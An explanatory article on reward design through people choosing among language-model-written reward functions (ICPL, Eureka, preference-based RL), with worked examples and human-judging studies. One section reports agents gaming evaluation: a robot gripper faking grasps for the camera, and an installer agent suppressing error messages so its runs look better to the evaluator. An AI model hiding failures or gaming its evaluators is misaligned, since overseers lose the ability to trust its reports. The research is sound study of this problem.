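# Specifying an AI system's objective by choosing among candidate reward functions

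## What does it mean to specify a goal by choosing among reward functions?

Reinforcement learning is a way of training software by trial and error. An agent acts in an environment, gets a number after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. The rule that produces the numbers is the reward function, usually a short program. A person specifies the agent's goal by writing this function, because it determines what the agent will learn to do. Choosing among reward functions is a method for people who have a goal but can't write it as a program. A language model writes several candidate reward functions, a computer trains an agent on each, and the person watches the results and picks one.

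A simulated humanoid that has to run is a useful example. The Farama Foundation, which maintains a standard library of test environments, documents one with a torso, two arms and two legs. At every step the agent receives 348 numbers describing the state of the body and sets 17 torques. Its policy is the rule that determines the torques from those numbers. Before training, the policy is roughly random and the humanoid falls over. Training runs the policy for many steps and gradually shifts it towards actions that tend to lead to higher reward. A rollout is one recorded run of the finished policy, which a person can watch as a video.

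According to the Farama Foundation's *mo humanoid* page, the standard reward function weights forward velocity at 1.25 and the control cost, a penalty for moving the joints, at 0.1. A step at 2 metres per second with a control cost of 3 therefore earns 2.5 minus 0.3, or 2.2. Neither term depends on whether the humanoid alternates its legs or faces the way it is going, though anybody who asks for running has both in mind.

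Gaps like this can let a policy earn high reward for behavior the designer didn't want. HumanoidBench, another set of simulated humanoid tasks, has hand-written rewards for walking and crawling. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports on 67 policies trained for those two tasks. Nine of them earned more than 75% of the hand-written reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural; some flailed wildly. To check that training wasn't the cause, the researchers also scripted two policies, which earned comparable reward by hopping while facing backwards and by rocking in place. The study used only two raters, both of whom had co-written the paper, but other raters would be very unlikely to call hopping backwards or rocking in place walking.

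Adding terms to a reward function has limited benefit because they must be combined into a single number, which fixes every trade-off between them. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a humanoid that should push a heavy object to a target. It must walk to the object without falling, make contact, and push smoothly. The agent may throw the object if most of the reward comes from the object's arrival, or stand still if most comes from keeping balance. In practice, people adjust the weights until the behaviour seems acceptable. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said their resulting rewards were suboptimal.

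A viewer, on the other hand, can reject the backwards hopper after a couple of seconds of video. Someone writing a reward function has to anticipate every odd behaviour that might score well and rule it out in terms of positions and velocities, while a viewer only has to judge the behaviours that turned up. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about language: a reward function for "following instructions" is hard to write, but checking whether someone followed an instruction is fairly easy. Judging from video has this advantage only where the video shows what matters, as it mostly does for running.

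### The reward design problem

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) distinguished between the reward an agent learns from and the fitness by which its designer judges the outcome. Singh, Lewis and colleagues treated the idea at greater length in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, calling it the optimal reward framework. Ma and colleagues restate it as the "reward design problem", and later work uses that name.

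The problem has a space of possible reward functions $\mathcal{R}$, a learning algorithm $A_M$ that turns any one of them into a policy in environment $M$, and a fitness function $F$ that grades the policy. The task is to find

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(A_M(R))\big].$$

To evaluate a reward function $R$, we train a policy on it, grade the policy with $F$, and average the grade over the randomness of training. The best reward function has the highest average grade. In the humanoid task from the benchmark that Ma and colleagues used, the instruction is to run as fast as possible, and $F$ is how far the humanoid has advanced since the previous step. Measures like this, which come with the benchmark and represent success at the task, are called task scores.

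Training directly on fitness, $F$, sometimes works, but an agent can learn poorly from it, especially when success is rare and nothing signals progress. Singh and colleagues showed this in a six-by-six grid with boxes in two of its corners. An agent could open a box and eat the food inside if it did so on the next step. Fitness was the number of meals. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, and the best one did reward eating. It also penalized a hungry agent less when a box was half open (a reward of −0.01 instead of −0.05), although opening a box did not itself count toward fitness. Agents trained on this reward learned to reach the boxes before they held any food, and over a lifetime they ate more than agents whose reward depended only on eating.

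So a good reward function need not resemble the goal. Its quality depends on the policy that a particular learning algorithm learns from it. One can't judge that reliably by reading the function, only by training a policy and examining how it behaves.

### Putting a person where the fitness function was

There is no formula for "runs the way a person runs", so a person has to judge the behavior. Yu and colleagues formalize this as a variant of the reward design problem that keeps the environment, the space of reward functions and the learning algorithm, but replaces $F$ with a set of preferences. Each preference ranks one trajectory (a sequence of situations and actions) above another. A policy satisfies a preference if it is more likely to produce the higher-ranked trajectory. The goal is to find a reward function whose trained policy satisfies the whole set of preferences as far as possible.

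A fitness function can score any policy at any time, and it gives the same score each time. A person gets tired, and only ranks the policies they are shown. If three humanoids run at 1, 4 and 4.1 metres per second, their scores show that two are nearly tied, but a ranking doesn't. A ranking also doesn't show whether the best policy is any good, since every humanoid may have fallen.

People were selecting designs by eye long before anyone applied the idea to reward functions. Evolutionary computation keeps a population of candidate designs, discards the weak ones, and breeds new ones from the rest by recombination and mutation. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) defines the interactive version as the same technique with a human user in place of the fitness function. This version goes back to 1986, when Richard Dawkins bred insect-like drawings by repeatedly selecting the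 ones he liked. Takagi's survey covers about 250 papers, with applications from coffee blending to hearing aids. In one project, children chose among nine moving Lego robots, and five to seven generations were enough to produce interesting movement. Fatigue was a persistent problem and usually limited users to 10 or 20 generations. Moving candidates were more tiring to judge than still ones, because viewers had to compare the one now playing with others from memory.

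Brochu, Brochu and de Freitas (2010), in *A Bayesian Interactive Optimization Approach to Procedural Animation Design*, tried to learn more from each choice. Their smoke animation system had 12 parameters that even its developers struggled to set. Users saw four rendered animations at a time and picked the one they preferred. A statistical model then estimated how much the user would like any other setting and proposed four more, some promising and some unexplored. In a test where users had to find a given target, the average error was 0.22 after about 25 animations with the gallery of four, 0.36 after about 14 with two at a time, and 0.31 after about 28 with numerical ratings. Brochu and colleagues conclude that preferences make better use of people's time than ratings. That seems right for the number of animations viewed, but ratings were slightly more accurate than pairs, and results varied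 widely in every condition. The team stopped testing novices with only the manual controls because they became so frustrated.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

In all of this work, the person picks the product itself, an image or an animation. Training an agent requires a reward function that can score each of millions of steps, far too many for a person to watch. The usual approach is preference-based reinforcement learning, in which a person compares a small sample of behaviour and a reward model, typically a neural network, learns to predict the comparisons. The reward model then scores the behaviour the person didn't see.

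Christiano, Leike and colleagues made this work at scale in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to reach goals that people can recognise but not necessarily demonstrate. Their system runs three processes at the same time. The agent acts and improves its policy against the current reward model. The system shows a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour, and the person says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. The reward model updates to fit all the answers so far.

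The link between rewards and answers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into scores. Write $\hat r(A)$ for the sum of the rewards that the model predicts over clip $A$. The probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat r(A)}}{e^{\hat r(A)} + e^{\hat r(B)}}.$$

Suppose the model currently gives a clip of the humanoid striding a total of 3 and a clip of it shuffling a total of 2. The formula gives $20.1/(20.1+7.4)$, a 73% chance that the person prefers the stride. If the person does prefer the stride, the penalty on the model is the negative logarithm of 0.73, about 0.31. If they prefer the shuffle, the penalty is 1.31, and training narrows the gap between the two totals or reverses it. Totals of 103 and 102 would give the same 73% because only the difference matters, so comparisons can't determine the absolute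 level of the reward. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to 71% and caps the predicted chance of any answer at 95%.

With 700 human comparisons per task, this method came close to ordinary training on the true reward across a set of simulated robot tasks. The researchers also used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated hopping robot to do backflips in under an hour, though nobody had a reward function for backflips. However, people had to keep providing comparisons as the agent changed. When the team collected them only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same volley endlessly. Some tasks also need far more comparisons. Yu and colleagues cite a simulated button-pressing task that needed over 10,000, which they attribute to the reward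 model starting from scratch, with no prior information about what a button is.

When a person specifies a goal by choosing among reward functions, they choose between finished programs. Each program has already been used in a full training run, and the person picks a program by picking the video of its result. In-Context Preference Learning (ICPL), the method of Yu and colleagues, then puts the best and worst picks into a language model's prompt and asks for better programs. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, each answer is a training example that slightly adjusts a network's weights, and the network learns the reward function from hundreds of these answers.

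A single choice can therefore specify a lot about the goal. The language model has already written forward speed and torso height into the program, so the person only has to choose. Engineers can also read the terms of the chosen program, which they can't do with a neural network.

The drawback is that the person can only choose from the candidates on offer. If none of them has a term for swinging the arms, the person has to hope that the language model adds one in a later round. A reward model can in principle learn to reward arm-swinging once enough comparisons favour it. Mistakes also matter more when choosing among candidates, because one careless pick from a handful of videos selects the wrong program, while one careless answer among 900 hardly affects a reward model.

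## How does a choice between videos become a new reward function?

Nobody trains the language model during an ICPL run. The method relies on in-context learning, which is a language model's ability to adapt to examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Only the prompt differs from one round to the next, so whatever a choice contributes has to reach the model as text. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot In-Context Preference Learning Using Large Language Models*, the first version of the ICPL paper, give the procedure as pseudocode and print the prompts. Each round goes like this:

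1. The language model writes six candidate reward functions.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains one policy on each of them.
3. The simulator renders a video of each trained policy.
4. The chooser picks the best video and the worst.
5. A script builds a new prompt around the two reward functions behind those videos, and the model uses it to write the next six.

A run has five rounds, each with one winning video. The chooser then picks the best of the five winners, and the reward function behind that video is the result. The chooser is either a person or a program that simulates one. The program picks by the benchmark's task score, so it never makes a mistake. Yu and colleagues used a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to write the reward functions in runs with the simulated chooser, and the later GPT-4o in runs with volunteers.

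### What the model knows before anyone chooses

The model writes the first six candidates from general instructions, a task description and part of the simulator's source code. The instructions come almost word for word from Eureka, the system of Ma and colleagues, and both systems give the model the role of a "reward engineer". Eureka's language model also writes reward functions and improves them over several rounds, but Eureka uses the task score to choose which one to improve, and its main experiments don't involve people watching videos.

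The task description is a single line, such as the instruction to run as fast as possible. The source code is only the part of the simulator that computes the agent's observations. Ma and colleagues wrote a script to cut the rest, because longer prompts cost more and some environments would not have fitted into the prompt at all. For the humanoid this leaves about a page of formulas, with variables for the position and velocity of the torso, the angles and forces at the joints, the agent's latest actions, and the direction in which the torso points. (This humanoid has 108 observations and 21 actions, so it is a different body from the Farama Foundation's, though it has a similar task.)

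The prompt requires reward functions to use only variables from this code. The simulator doesn't compute noise, so someone who wants the humanoid to run quietly will never see a candidate that penalizes noise. A penalty on the forces at the feet might have a similar effect.

For running, the available variables are very helpful. The humanoid code that Ma and colleagues print computes the distance to a target, both now and one step earlier, and the task score is the change between the two. Yu and colleagues never show the model the score or its formula, but the prompt includes the variables needed to calculate it from the start. Their other humanoid task, jumping "like a real human", has no such variable. The model can find the torso's height in the code, but it has to infer how height, joint angles and contact forces relate to a human-looking jump.

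The prompt also requires each reward function to return its total and the value of each component, meaning each term in the sum. It suggests putting components through an exponential with an adjustable number called a temperature. A posture component might be $e^{h/T}$, where $h$ is the height of the torso in metres and $T$ is the temperature. With $T = 1$, raising the torso from 1.0 to 1.2 metres increases this component from 2.7 to 3.3. With $T = 10$, it increases from 1.11 to 1.13, so the agent gains almost nothing by standing taller. Changing one number can therefore make a component matter a lot or hardly at all, and many of the model's later edits do this.

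### From six programs to six videos

The model writes all six candidates from the same prompt, so they differ only because its output is partly random. Some won't run, for instance because they use a variable that doesn't exist, so the system has the model rewrite those until all six run. Eureka had no such check and instead generated 16 candidates per round, which was enough for at least one to run in the first round in every environment. The check seems well worth having when a person is choosing, since without it they might wait for the training to finish and then find only two videos. But it doesn't test whether a candidate makes sense, so a program that rewards the humanoid for lying down would pass.

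Yu and colleagues observed that performance depends on how varied the first candidates are. They list this variety as a limitation, and their method has no way to increase it beyond what the model happens to produce.

Training uses PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in a robot simulator called IsaacGym. The simulator comes with training settings for each task, which Ma and colleagues note are meant to make the benchmark's hand-written reward functions work well. A new reward function might need other settings. Each candidate also gets only one training run, and the same reward function can produce a better or worse policy from one run to the next. So a bad video may mean that the reward function describes the wrong goal, that it describes the right goal in a way that is hard to learn from, or that the run was unlucky. The chooser can't tell which of these happened, and the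 label "bad" that the language model later receives doesn't distinguish them either.

Yu and colleagues report that training the 30 policies for the humanoid task took 16.4 hours, or about 33 minutes each. An experiment with a volunteer lasted two to three days, and for most of that time the volunteer had nothing to do. When a round's videos were ready, the volunteer compared them with the task description, typed the numbers of the best and worst videos, and pressed Enter.

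### How the prompt changes

The script now has two numbers from the chooser, say 3 and 5. It copies the code of the reward functions behind videos 3 and 5 into the new prompt. It then adds a reward trace for each function, which lists every component's values at regular intervals during training, along with their maximum, mean and minimum.

Ma and colleagues show how a model can use this feedback with a trace from one of Eureka's humanoid runs. The reward function had a velocity component and a posture component. During training, the velocity component rose from 1.05 to 204.21, while the posture component stayed between 3.02 and 3.33. The model wrote that the posture component barely changed and so had little effect on learning. It raised the velocity component's temperature from 1 to 5 and the posture component's from 1 to 10, and added a penalty for energetic actions. The new temperature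 reduces the velocity component from about 200 to about 3 at the speed the humanoid had reached. The next policy had a task score of 4.37, up from 3.79.

These edits closely follow tips in the prompt, which ICPL also took from Eureka. According to the tips, the model should rescale, rewrite or drop a component that stays nearly constant during training, and scale down one that is much larger than the others. In the previous round of the same Eureka run, the model dropped a component that had been zero throughout. The tips are about whether an agent can learn from a reward function, and they are the same whatever the chooser wants. Some of the improvement in an ICPL run could therefore come from the traces and the tips, with the picks contributing only the starting point.

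Eureka's traces had two more lines, which listed the task score and how long the agent's attempts lasted throughout training. ICPL leaves out both, along with a tip for the model to start again if the agent almost never succeeded. Without the score, a trace can't show whether the behaviour is any good, so that information has to come from the chooser's picks. For example, a velocity component of 204 shows that the policy learned to move forward quickly, but the humanoid could be running or throwing itself forward and falling.

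Two short sentences near the end of the prompt label one reward function as the good example and the other as the bad example. The prompt introduces these labels as "the most important information". Yu and colleagues then instruct the model to modify the good example and not to base anything on the code of the bad one, which is included only for contrast. Since the two reward functions usually differ in several ways, the model has to guess which differences made one video better than the other.

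From the third round on, the prompt also includes a history of earlier winners, with the reward trace of each one and a description of how each winner differs from the one before. A second language model writes these descriptions from the task description and the code of the two reward functions being compared. Yu and colleagues ask it to state only the differences. By the fifth round, the main model gets the code of the latest good and bad examples, five reward traces (for those two and the three earlier winners), and three descriptions of differences. Eureka kept only the latest reward function and its trace. Yu and colleagues also tested removing the extra parts, with mixed results.

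The history has a weakness because the chooser doesn't compare winners from different rounds until the end of the run. The winner of round three beat the five other candidates in that round, but the winner of round two was not among them. The description of how the two winners differ might therefore describe a change for the worse, and the prompt has no scores that would reveal this. Because quality can fall from one round to the next in ICPL, the chooser has to make a last choice among the round winners. This would be unnecessary if each winner also competed in the next round, since the final winner would then be the best so far, at least for a consistent chooser.

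The script builds each prompt from scratch and keeps nothing else from earlier rounds. It drops old bad examples and never includes the four candidates that were neither best nor worst.

### What the person contributes

A volunteer in a five-round run enters 11 numbers, two per round and one at the end. They never see a reward function and give no reasons for their picks. The sampling, training, traces, descriptions of differences and tips are all automatic. The only other place where someone states the goal is the task description, which the researchers wrote before the run started.

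Each pick selects a whole program, so it can bring in things the volunteer never asked for. If the reward function behind the best-looking humanoid includes a penalty on joint forces, that penalty goes into the next prompt as part of the good example. The volunteer doesn't know the penalty exists and may not care about joint forces. The volunteer's picks also determine the history, which consists entirely of past winners.

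Researchers who work on preference-based reinforcement learning usually measure human effort by the number of pairwise comparisons, so Yu and colleagues convert the picks into that unit. To find the best of six videos, one can compare two of them, keep the better one, compare it with the next, and so on, which takes five comparisons. Finding the worst of the remaining five takes another four. That makes 9 per round and 45 over five rounds. Choosing among the five winners takes four more, for a total of 49. With $K$ candidates per round and $N$ rounds, the general formula is

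$$N\big[(K-1) + (K-2)\big] + (N-1) = 2N(K-1) - 1.$$

Nobody counted how many comparisons the volunteers made, and fewer than 49 would be enough. One could compare the six videos in three pairs, then find the best of the three winners with two more comparisons and the worst of the three losers with another two. That is seven comparisons per round instead of nine. The worst pick in round five could also be skipped, because no prompt comes after it. With both changes, the total would be 37.

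However, each of these comparisons is between videos of whole runs, which take longer to watch than the one- to two-second clips that Christiano and colleagues used, so the same number of comparisons can take quite different amounts of work. To account for this, Yu and colleagues also used whole runs for the preference-based method they compared with ICPL.

### Five rounds with the humanoid

Yu and colleagues publish the winning code from every round of one humanoid run. A simulated chooser made the picks, so the good example in each round was the candidate with the highest task score and the bad example was the one with the lowest. For this task the score is essentially the humanoid's forward speed. The winner of round one was

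$$R = 0.5\,e^{\,v-5} + 0.25\,e^{-0.5\,|v-5|} + 0.25\,e^{-0.1\sum_i a_i^2},$$

where $v$ is the forward speed in metres per second and the $a_i$ are the 21 actions. The first term is the speed term. The second is highest when the humanoid moves at exactly 5 metres per second, and the third is highest when it uses small actions, which should make its movement smoother.

The model made up the target of 5 metres per second. The task is to run as fast as possible, so a term that favours slowing down to 5 makes little sense. It does no serious harm, because the speed term grows so quickly that running faster always increases the total. The two terms add up to 0.75 at 5 metres per second and 3.8 at 7.

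| Round | Speed weight | Target-speed weight | Small-actions weight | Upright weight | Other changes | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – | – | 5.803 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | none | 6.113 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.15 | – | actions: 0.1 becomes 0.15 in the exponent | 7.915 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – | actions: back to 0.1; target speed: 0.5 becomes 0.35 in the exponent | 8.125 |
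| 5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | new upright term | 8.232 |

According to Ma and colleagues, a model can edit a reward function by changing a number in an existing component, changing a component's formula, or adding a new component. In this run, the model only changes numbers in rounds two to four, and it adds a component in round five. It never rewrites a formula or removes anything. The odd target of 5 metres per second is still in the final reward function, even though the humanoid is by then running at about 8 metres per second.

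The edit in round two only moves weight from the other terms to speed. This might help an agent early in training that can either stand still or run at 3 metres per second with moderate effort (say the squares of its actions add up to 5). With the weights from round one, standing still earns 0.27 per step, nearly all of it for not moving its joints, and running earns 0.31, which is only 14% more. With the reward function from round four, standing still earns 0.12 and running earns 0.22, or 78% more, so the agent has a much clearer incentive to run. At 8 metres per second, the speed term accounts for about 98% of the reward in round one and 99% in round four, so the weights hardly matter. The reweighting therefore probably helped most early in training.

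The biggest improvement, 1.8 points, came in round three, and the code doesn't really explain it. The model made the small-actions term more sensitive but also reduced its weight. At the same moderate effort, moving loses the agent 0.079 per step in both rounds two and three, so the two changes cancel out. The only other change was another shift of 0.1 in the speed weight, and a shift of that size had added only 0.3 points in round two. Equal shifts don't have to have equal effects, but with a single training run per reward function, some of the improvement may be luck.

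In round four the model reversed its change to the small-actions term and weakened the effect of the target speed. Weakening the target made sense because the humanoid was already running well above 5 metres per second, though deleting it would have been simpler. The score rose by 0.2.

Round five added the term $e^{-(1-u)}$, where $u$ is 1 when the torso is upright and 0 when it is horizontal. The model gave this term a weight of 0.1 and lowered the speed weight from 0.8 to 0.7, so the weights still summed to 1, as in every earlier round. The new term adds 0.1 per step when the humanoid is upright and 0.037 when it is lying flat. The speed term adds about 14 at 8 metres per second, so the upright term can hardly influence a fast runner, though it might help a beginner stay on its feet. The score rose by another 0.1, which is too little to attribute to any particular edit from one run.

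The language model must have added the upright term from either general knowledge about running robots or the variable for the torso's direction in the simulator's code. The simulated chooser picks by task score alone, and the task score doesn't measure posture, so none of its picks could have conveyed a preference for an upright humanoid. The chooser then favoured the candidate with this term because it was the fastest of the six.

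In the 2026 version of the paper, Yu and colleagues describe a similar pattern across running tasks. Early reward functions mostly reward forward speed, while later ones add terms for stability, such as uprightness or smoother actions, and rebalance the weights. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that preference feedback reshapes the reward function "toward a richer objective" and does more than select among samples. The published humanoid run supports this only weakly. Its reward function included a term for smoother actions from the first round, and only one term was added, in the last round. By then, 96% of the total gain in score had already been achieved with the same three terms.

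## What must people be able to judge from a video?

The chooser in that humanoid run was a program that read the task score. A volunteer has only six videos and a one-line task description, so ICPL makes several assumptions about what people can do with them:

1. The video shows whether the policy succeeded.
2. The run in the video is typical of the policy.
3. The volunteer can compare the videos on what matters, such as speed.
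4. The volunteer's choices are stable and don't contradict one another.
5. The volunteer judges what the task asks for.

### Seeing whether the robot succeeded

In Anymal, one of the benchmark's tasks, a four-legged robot has to follow random commands for how fast to move in each direction and how fast to turn. The task score depends on the gap between the commanded and actual velocities. Yu and colleagues left this task out of their trials with volunteers because people could hardly tell from a video whether the robot was following its commands. A trot at 1 metre per second looks the same whether the command was 1 or 1.5. A simulated chooser doesn't have this problem, so its success on Anymal doesn't show how well a person would do.

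Two other tasks had a similar problem, but volunteers could still judge the videos. In both, a simulated hand has to turn an object to a target orientation, which the video displays nearby. Volunteers couldn't work out the angle between the object and the target at every moment, but they could watch how often the target changed, because a new one appears whenever the object comes within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of the old one. That is close to the task score, which counts consecutive successes. For Anymal, arrows showing the commanded and actual velocities might help in the same way.

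*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports the most recent measurements of how well people judge robot videos. Two raters scored 257 clips on how fully the robot had completed its task, without knowing which method had produced each clip. The researchers then compared the ratings with the benchmark's scores using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the clips in the same order and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

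| Benchmark | Clips | Rank correlation | Mean benchmark score | Mean human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

In Meta-World, a robot arm does things like opening drawers, and anyone can see whether a drawer is open. Several of the MuJoCo tasks are about speed, which is harder to judge by eye. Assistax simulates a robot arm that cares for a patient, for example by scratching an itch. The raters scored these clips almost twice as high as the benchmark did. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool was touching the right spot. Force is invisible too. One policy with a high reward in the scratching task at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons,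 enough to cause severe pain. (The Assistax correlation is itself uncertain. With only five tasks, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.76.)

HumanoidBench has the lowest correlation, but the raters were probably not at fault, because the benchmark also rewards behavior like hopping while facing backwards. A low correlation can therefore mean either that people couldn't see what mattered or that they saw something the benchmark doesn't measure.

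### When a policy only looks successful

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the method of Christiano and colleagues, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

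An illusion like this is worse than a careless answer because everyone who watches from the same camera is likely to make the same mistake, and collecting more comparisons would only reinforce it.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed the general problem. They assume that an evaluator sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer the run that seems more valuable given that belief. If the learning method takes these answers at face value, it trains the agent to maximise how good its runs look to the evaluator. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average true value of policy $\pi$'s runs and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ for their average apparent value. Let $\bar E^+(\pi)$ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates a run, and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ the average amount by which they underestimate one. Lang and colleagues define two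 kinds of failure by comparing $\pi$ with a truly optimal policy $\pi^*$:

- Deceptive inflation: $\bar E^+(\pi) > \bar E^+(\pi^*)$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)$. The evaluator overestimates the policy more, and it looks better than the optimal one.
- Overjustification: $\bar E^-(\pi) < \bar E^-(\pi^*)$ and $J(\pi) < J(\pi^*)$. The evaluator underestimates the policy less, but it is worth less than the optimal one.

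Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always look the same to the evaluator, then a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these failures.

Their example of deceptive inflation is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages in the log the evaluator reads. Suppose the installation works half the time, and the user values a success at 10, a failure with a visible error at −5, and a failure with a hidden error at −6, because they won't know that anything needs fixing. The average value is 0 if the agent never tries, $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-5) = 2.5$ if it tries and leaves errors visible, and 2 if it tries and hides them.

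But when the log contains nothing about the software, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If they think there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, such a log seems worth $0.1 \times (-6) = -0.6$. The agent that hides errors then seems worth $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-0.6) = 4.7$, well above 2.5, and training favours it. With these values, the evaluator would have to think a hidden failure at least 83% likely before visible errors looked better.

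Overjustification happens when evaluators are too suspicious. In the second example, a successful installation logs nothing unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which produces long output the user doesn't want. An evaluator who assumes that no log output means the agent did nothing will reward the long output. A robot might similarly learn to hold every object up to the camera, which would slow its work.

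Modelling what the evaluator can see and believes can sometimes correct for this. Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four versions of their examples, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary training found the optimal policy in none of them, and the corrected version found it in three, once by luck. Some different outcomes still look identical to the evaluator. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not error messages were switched off, so no number of comparisons can show whether the user values those two cases differently.

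ICPL is less exposed to this problem than the methods Lang and colleagues studied, because it doesn't train the agent to maximize the chooser's approval. A trick like the misplaced gripper would have to turn up by chance among the six candidates. But if it did, the chooser would probably pick that candidate, and its code would become the good example for the next round.

Camera position also influences judgement when nothing is hidden from view. In *Point of View* (Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), 24 people watched a robot drive past a group of pedestrians in virtual reality. They saw identical paths from overhead, from the position of the nearest pedestrian (0.95 metres from the robot at its closest), and from that of the farthest (about 2.5 metres). They found the robot significantly more disturbing from the nearest position than from either of the others. Ratings of how friendly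 and trustworthy it seemed didn't differ significantly between the overhead view and the other two. Someone who chooses a navigation policy from overhead videos may therefore pick one that bothers the people the robot passes.

### One run for a whole policy

A policy can behave differently from run to run. If a humanoid falls in one run out of five, a single video has an 80% chance of not showing a fall, and there is a 51% chance that none of three videos shows one. The task score varies less by chance because it averages over many copies of the environment running in parallel.

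In ICPL, the score and the video also come from different points in training. A reward function's score is the highest value the policy reached at any regular check during training, but the video shows the policy at the end. Suppose one humanoid reaches a score of 6 halfway through and then declines to 4, while another climbs to 5 and stays there. The simulated chooser picks the first, so a volunteer who judged the videos accurately and picked the second would be recorded as making a mistake.

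*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* avoided this complication by measuring the benchmark score on the same run that was filmed. Its correlations therefore show how well people judge the run they watch, but not how well that run represents the policy.

### Comparing speeds by eye

Yu and colleagues describe one volunteer's choices in the humanoid task in detail. These were the six policies in the first round:

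| Policy | Task score | Volunteer's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.593 | mostly spinning, ruled out |
| 2 | 2.744 | slower |
| 3 | 4.520 | fastest, chosen as best |
| 4 | 0.192 | mostly spinning, ruled out |
| 5 | 2.517 | slower |
| 6 | 5.937 | slightly slower than policy 3 |

The volunteer estimated speed from how quickly each robot went out of view. The volunteer correctly separated the spinners, the slow runners and the fast runners, but put the two fastest in the wrong order. Yu and colleagues attribute the mistake to small differences in the directions the robots ran.

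Direction can cause such an error. A humanoid running at 5.9 metres per second, at 40 degrees to the plane of the picture, crosses the screen no faster than one running straight across it at 4.5. But 40 degrees is a large angle, so this may not be the full explanation. The task score counts only progress towards a target, so a humanoid that ran at 5.9 metres per second but 40 degrees off course would also score about 4.5. A volunteer could reasonably have picked that humanoid, because the instruction didn't mention a direction. Policy 6 might also have slowed down by the end of training.

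The volunteer's pick scored 1.4 points, or 24%, below the best available policy. This doesn't seem to have done lasting damage, because their pick in round two scored 6.069, higher than the policy they had passed over. In round four they chose a policy that scored 6.363 over one that scored 6.813, a loss of 7%. The two policies' reward functions have the same five components and differ only in their weights and temperatures, which the language model would probably have adjusted again anyway. The volunteer's pick in round five scored 6.983.

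Mistakes like the one in round four are mostly harmless because people make them when the options are nearly equal. The Bradley-Terry model shows this well. If one of two videos is better by $d$, on the scale where the formula applies, the chance of picking the worse one is $1/(1+e^d)$, so the average loss is

$$\frac{d}{1+e^{d}}.$$

With a gap of 0.1, the person is wrong 48% of the time but loses only 0.05 on average. With a gap of 5, each mistake loses more, but the person is wrong just 0.7% of the time, so the average loss is 0.03. The average loss is highest, at 0.28, when the gap is about 1.3. Random mistakes also vary from round to round, so a later pick can make up for an earlier one.

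None of this applies to systematic errors. The misplaced gripper may be far worse than a real grasp and still be chosen every time. A milder example is timing how quickly a robot leaves the picture. In every round, all the volunteers who use this method will favour robots that run across the screen.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) tested how random errors affect learning in a door-opening task. Its method normally uses an AI model to compare images of the robot, but this test replaced the model with a program that had the right answers and gave wrong ones at a fixed rate. More accurate answers generally led to faster learning, and the agent still learned the task when every answer was wrong. But that agent also received the true reward for opening the door, with the comparisons only as extra guidance. An ICPL agent receives no true reward,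 so if the choosers were consistently wrong, nothing else would correct their errors.

### Giving the same answer twice

In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two raters rated some clips twice without being told they were repeats. On task completion, they gave exactly the same rating on a five-point scale in 84% of 19 repeats. On naturalness, meaning whether the robot did the task the way they expected, they did so in only 62% of 16. They also agreed with each other less on naturalness, with a correlation of 0.54 compared with 0.83 for completion. The samples are small, but the pattern is a concern because choosing among reward functions is most appealing for qualities like naturalness that nobody can write as a formula.

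The raters' confidence was of limited help in finding bad ratings. Their high-confidence completion ratings were closest to the benchmark score, but low-confidence ratings were slightly closer than medium-confidence ones, and the differences were within the margin of error.

People can be much less consistent when they judge text. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked at pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. The typical person's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of these pairs in one dataset, and on about a third in another. Some of the differences may be justified because the prompts weren't identical. Videos of a robot running are also simpler to judge than answers to sensitive questions.

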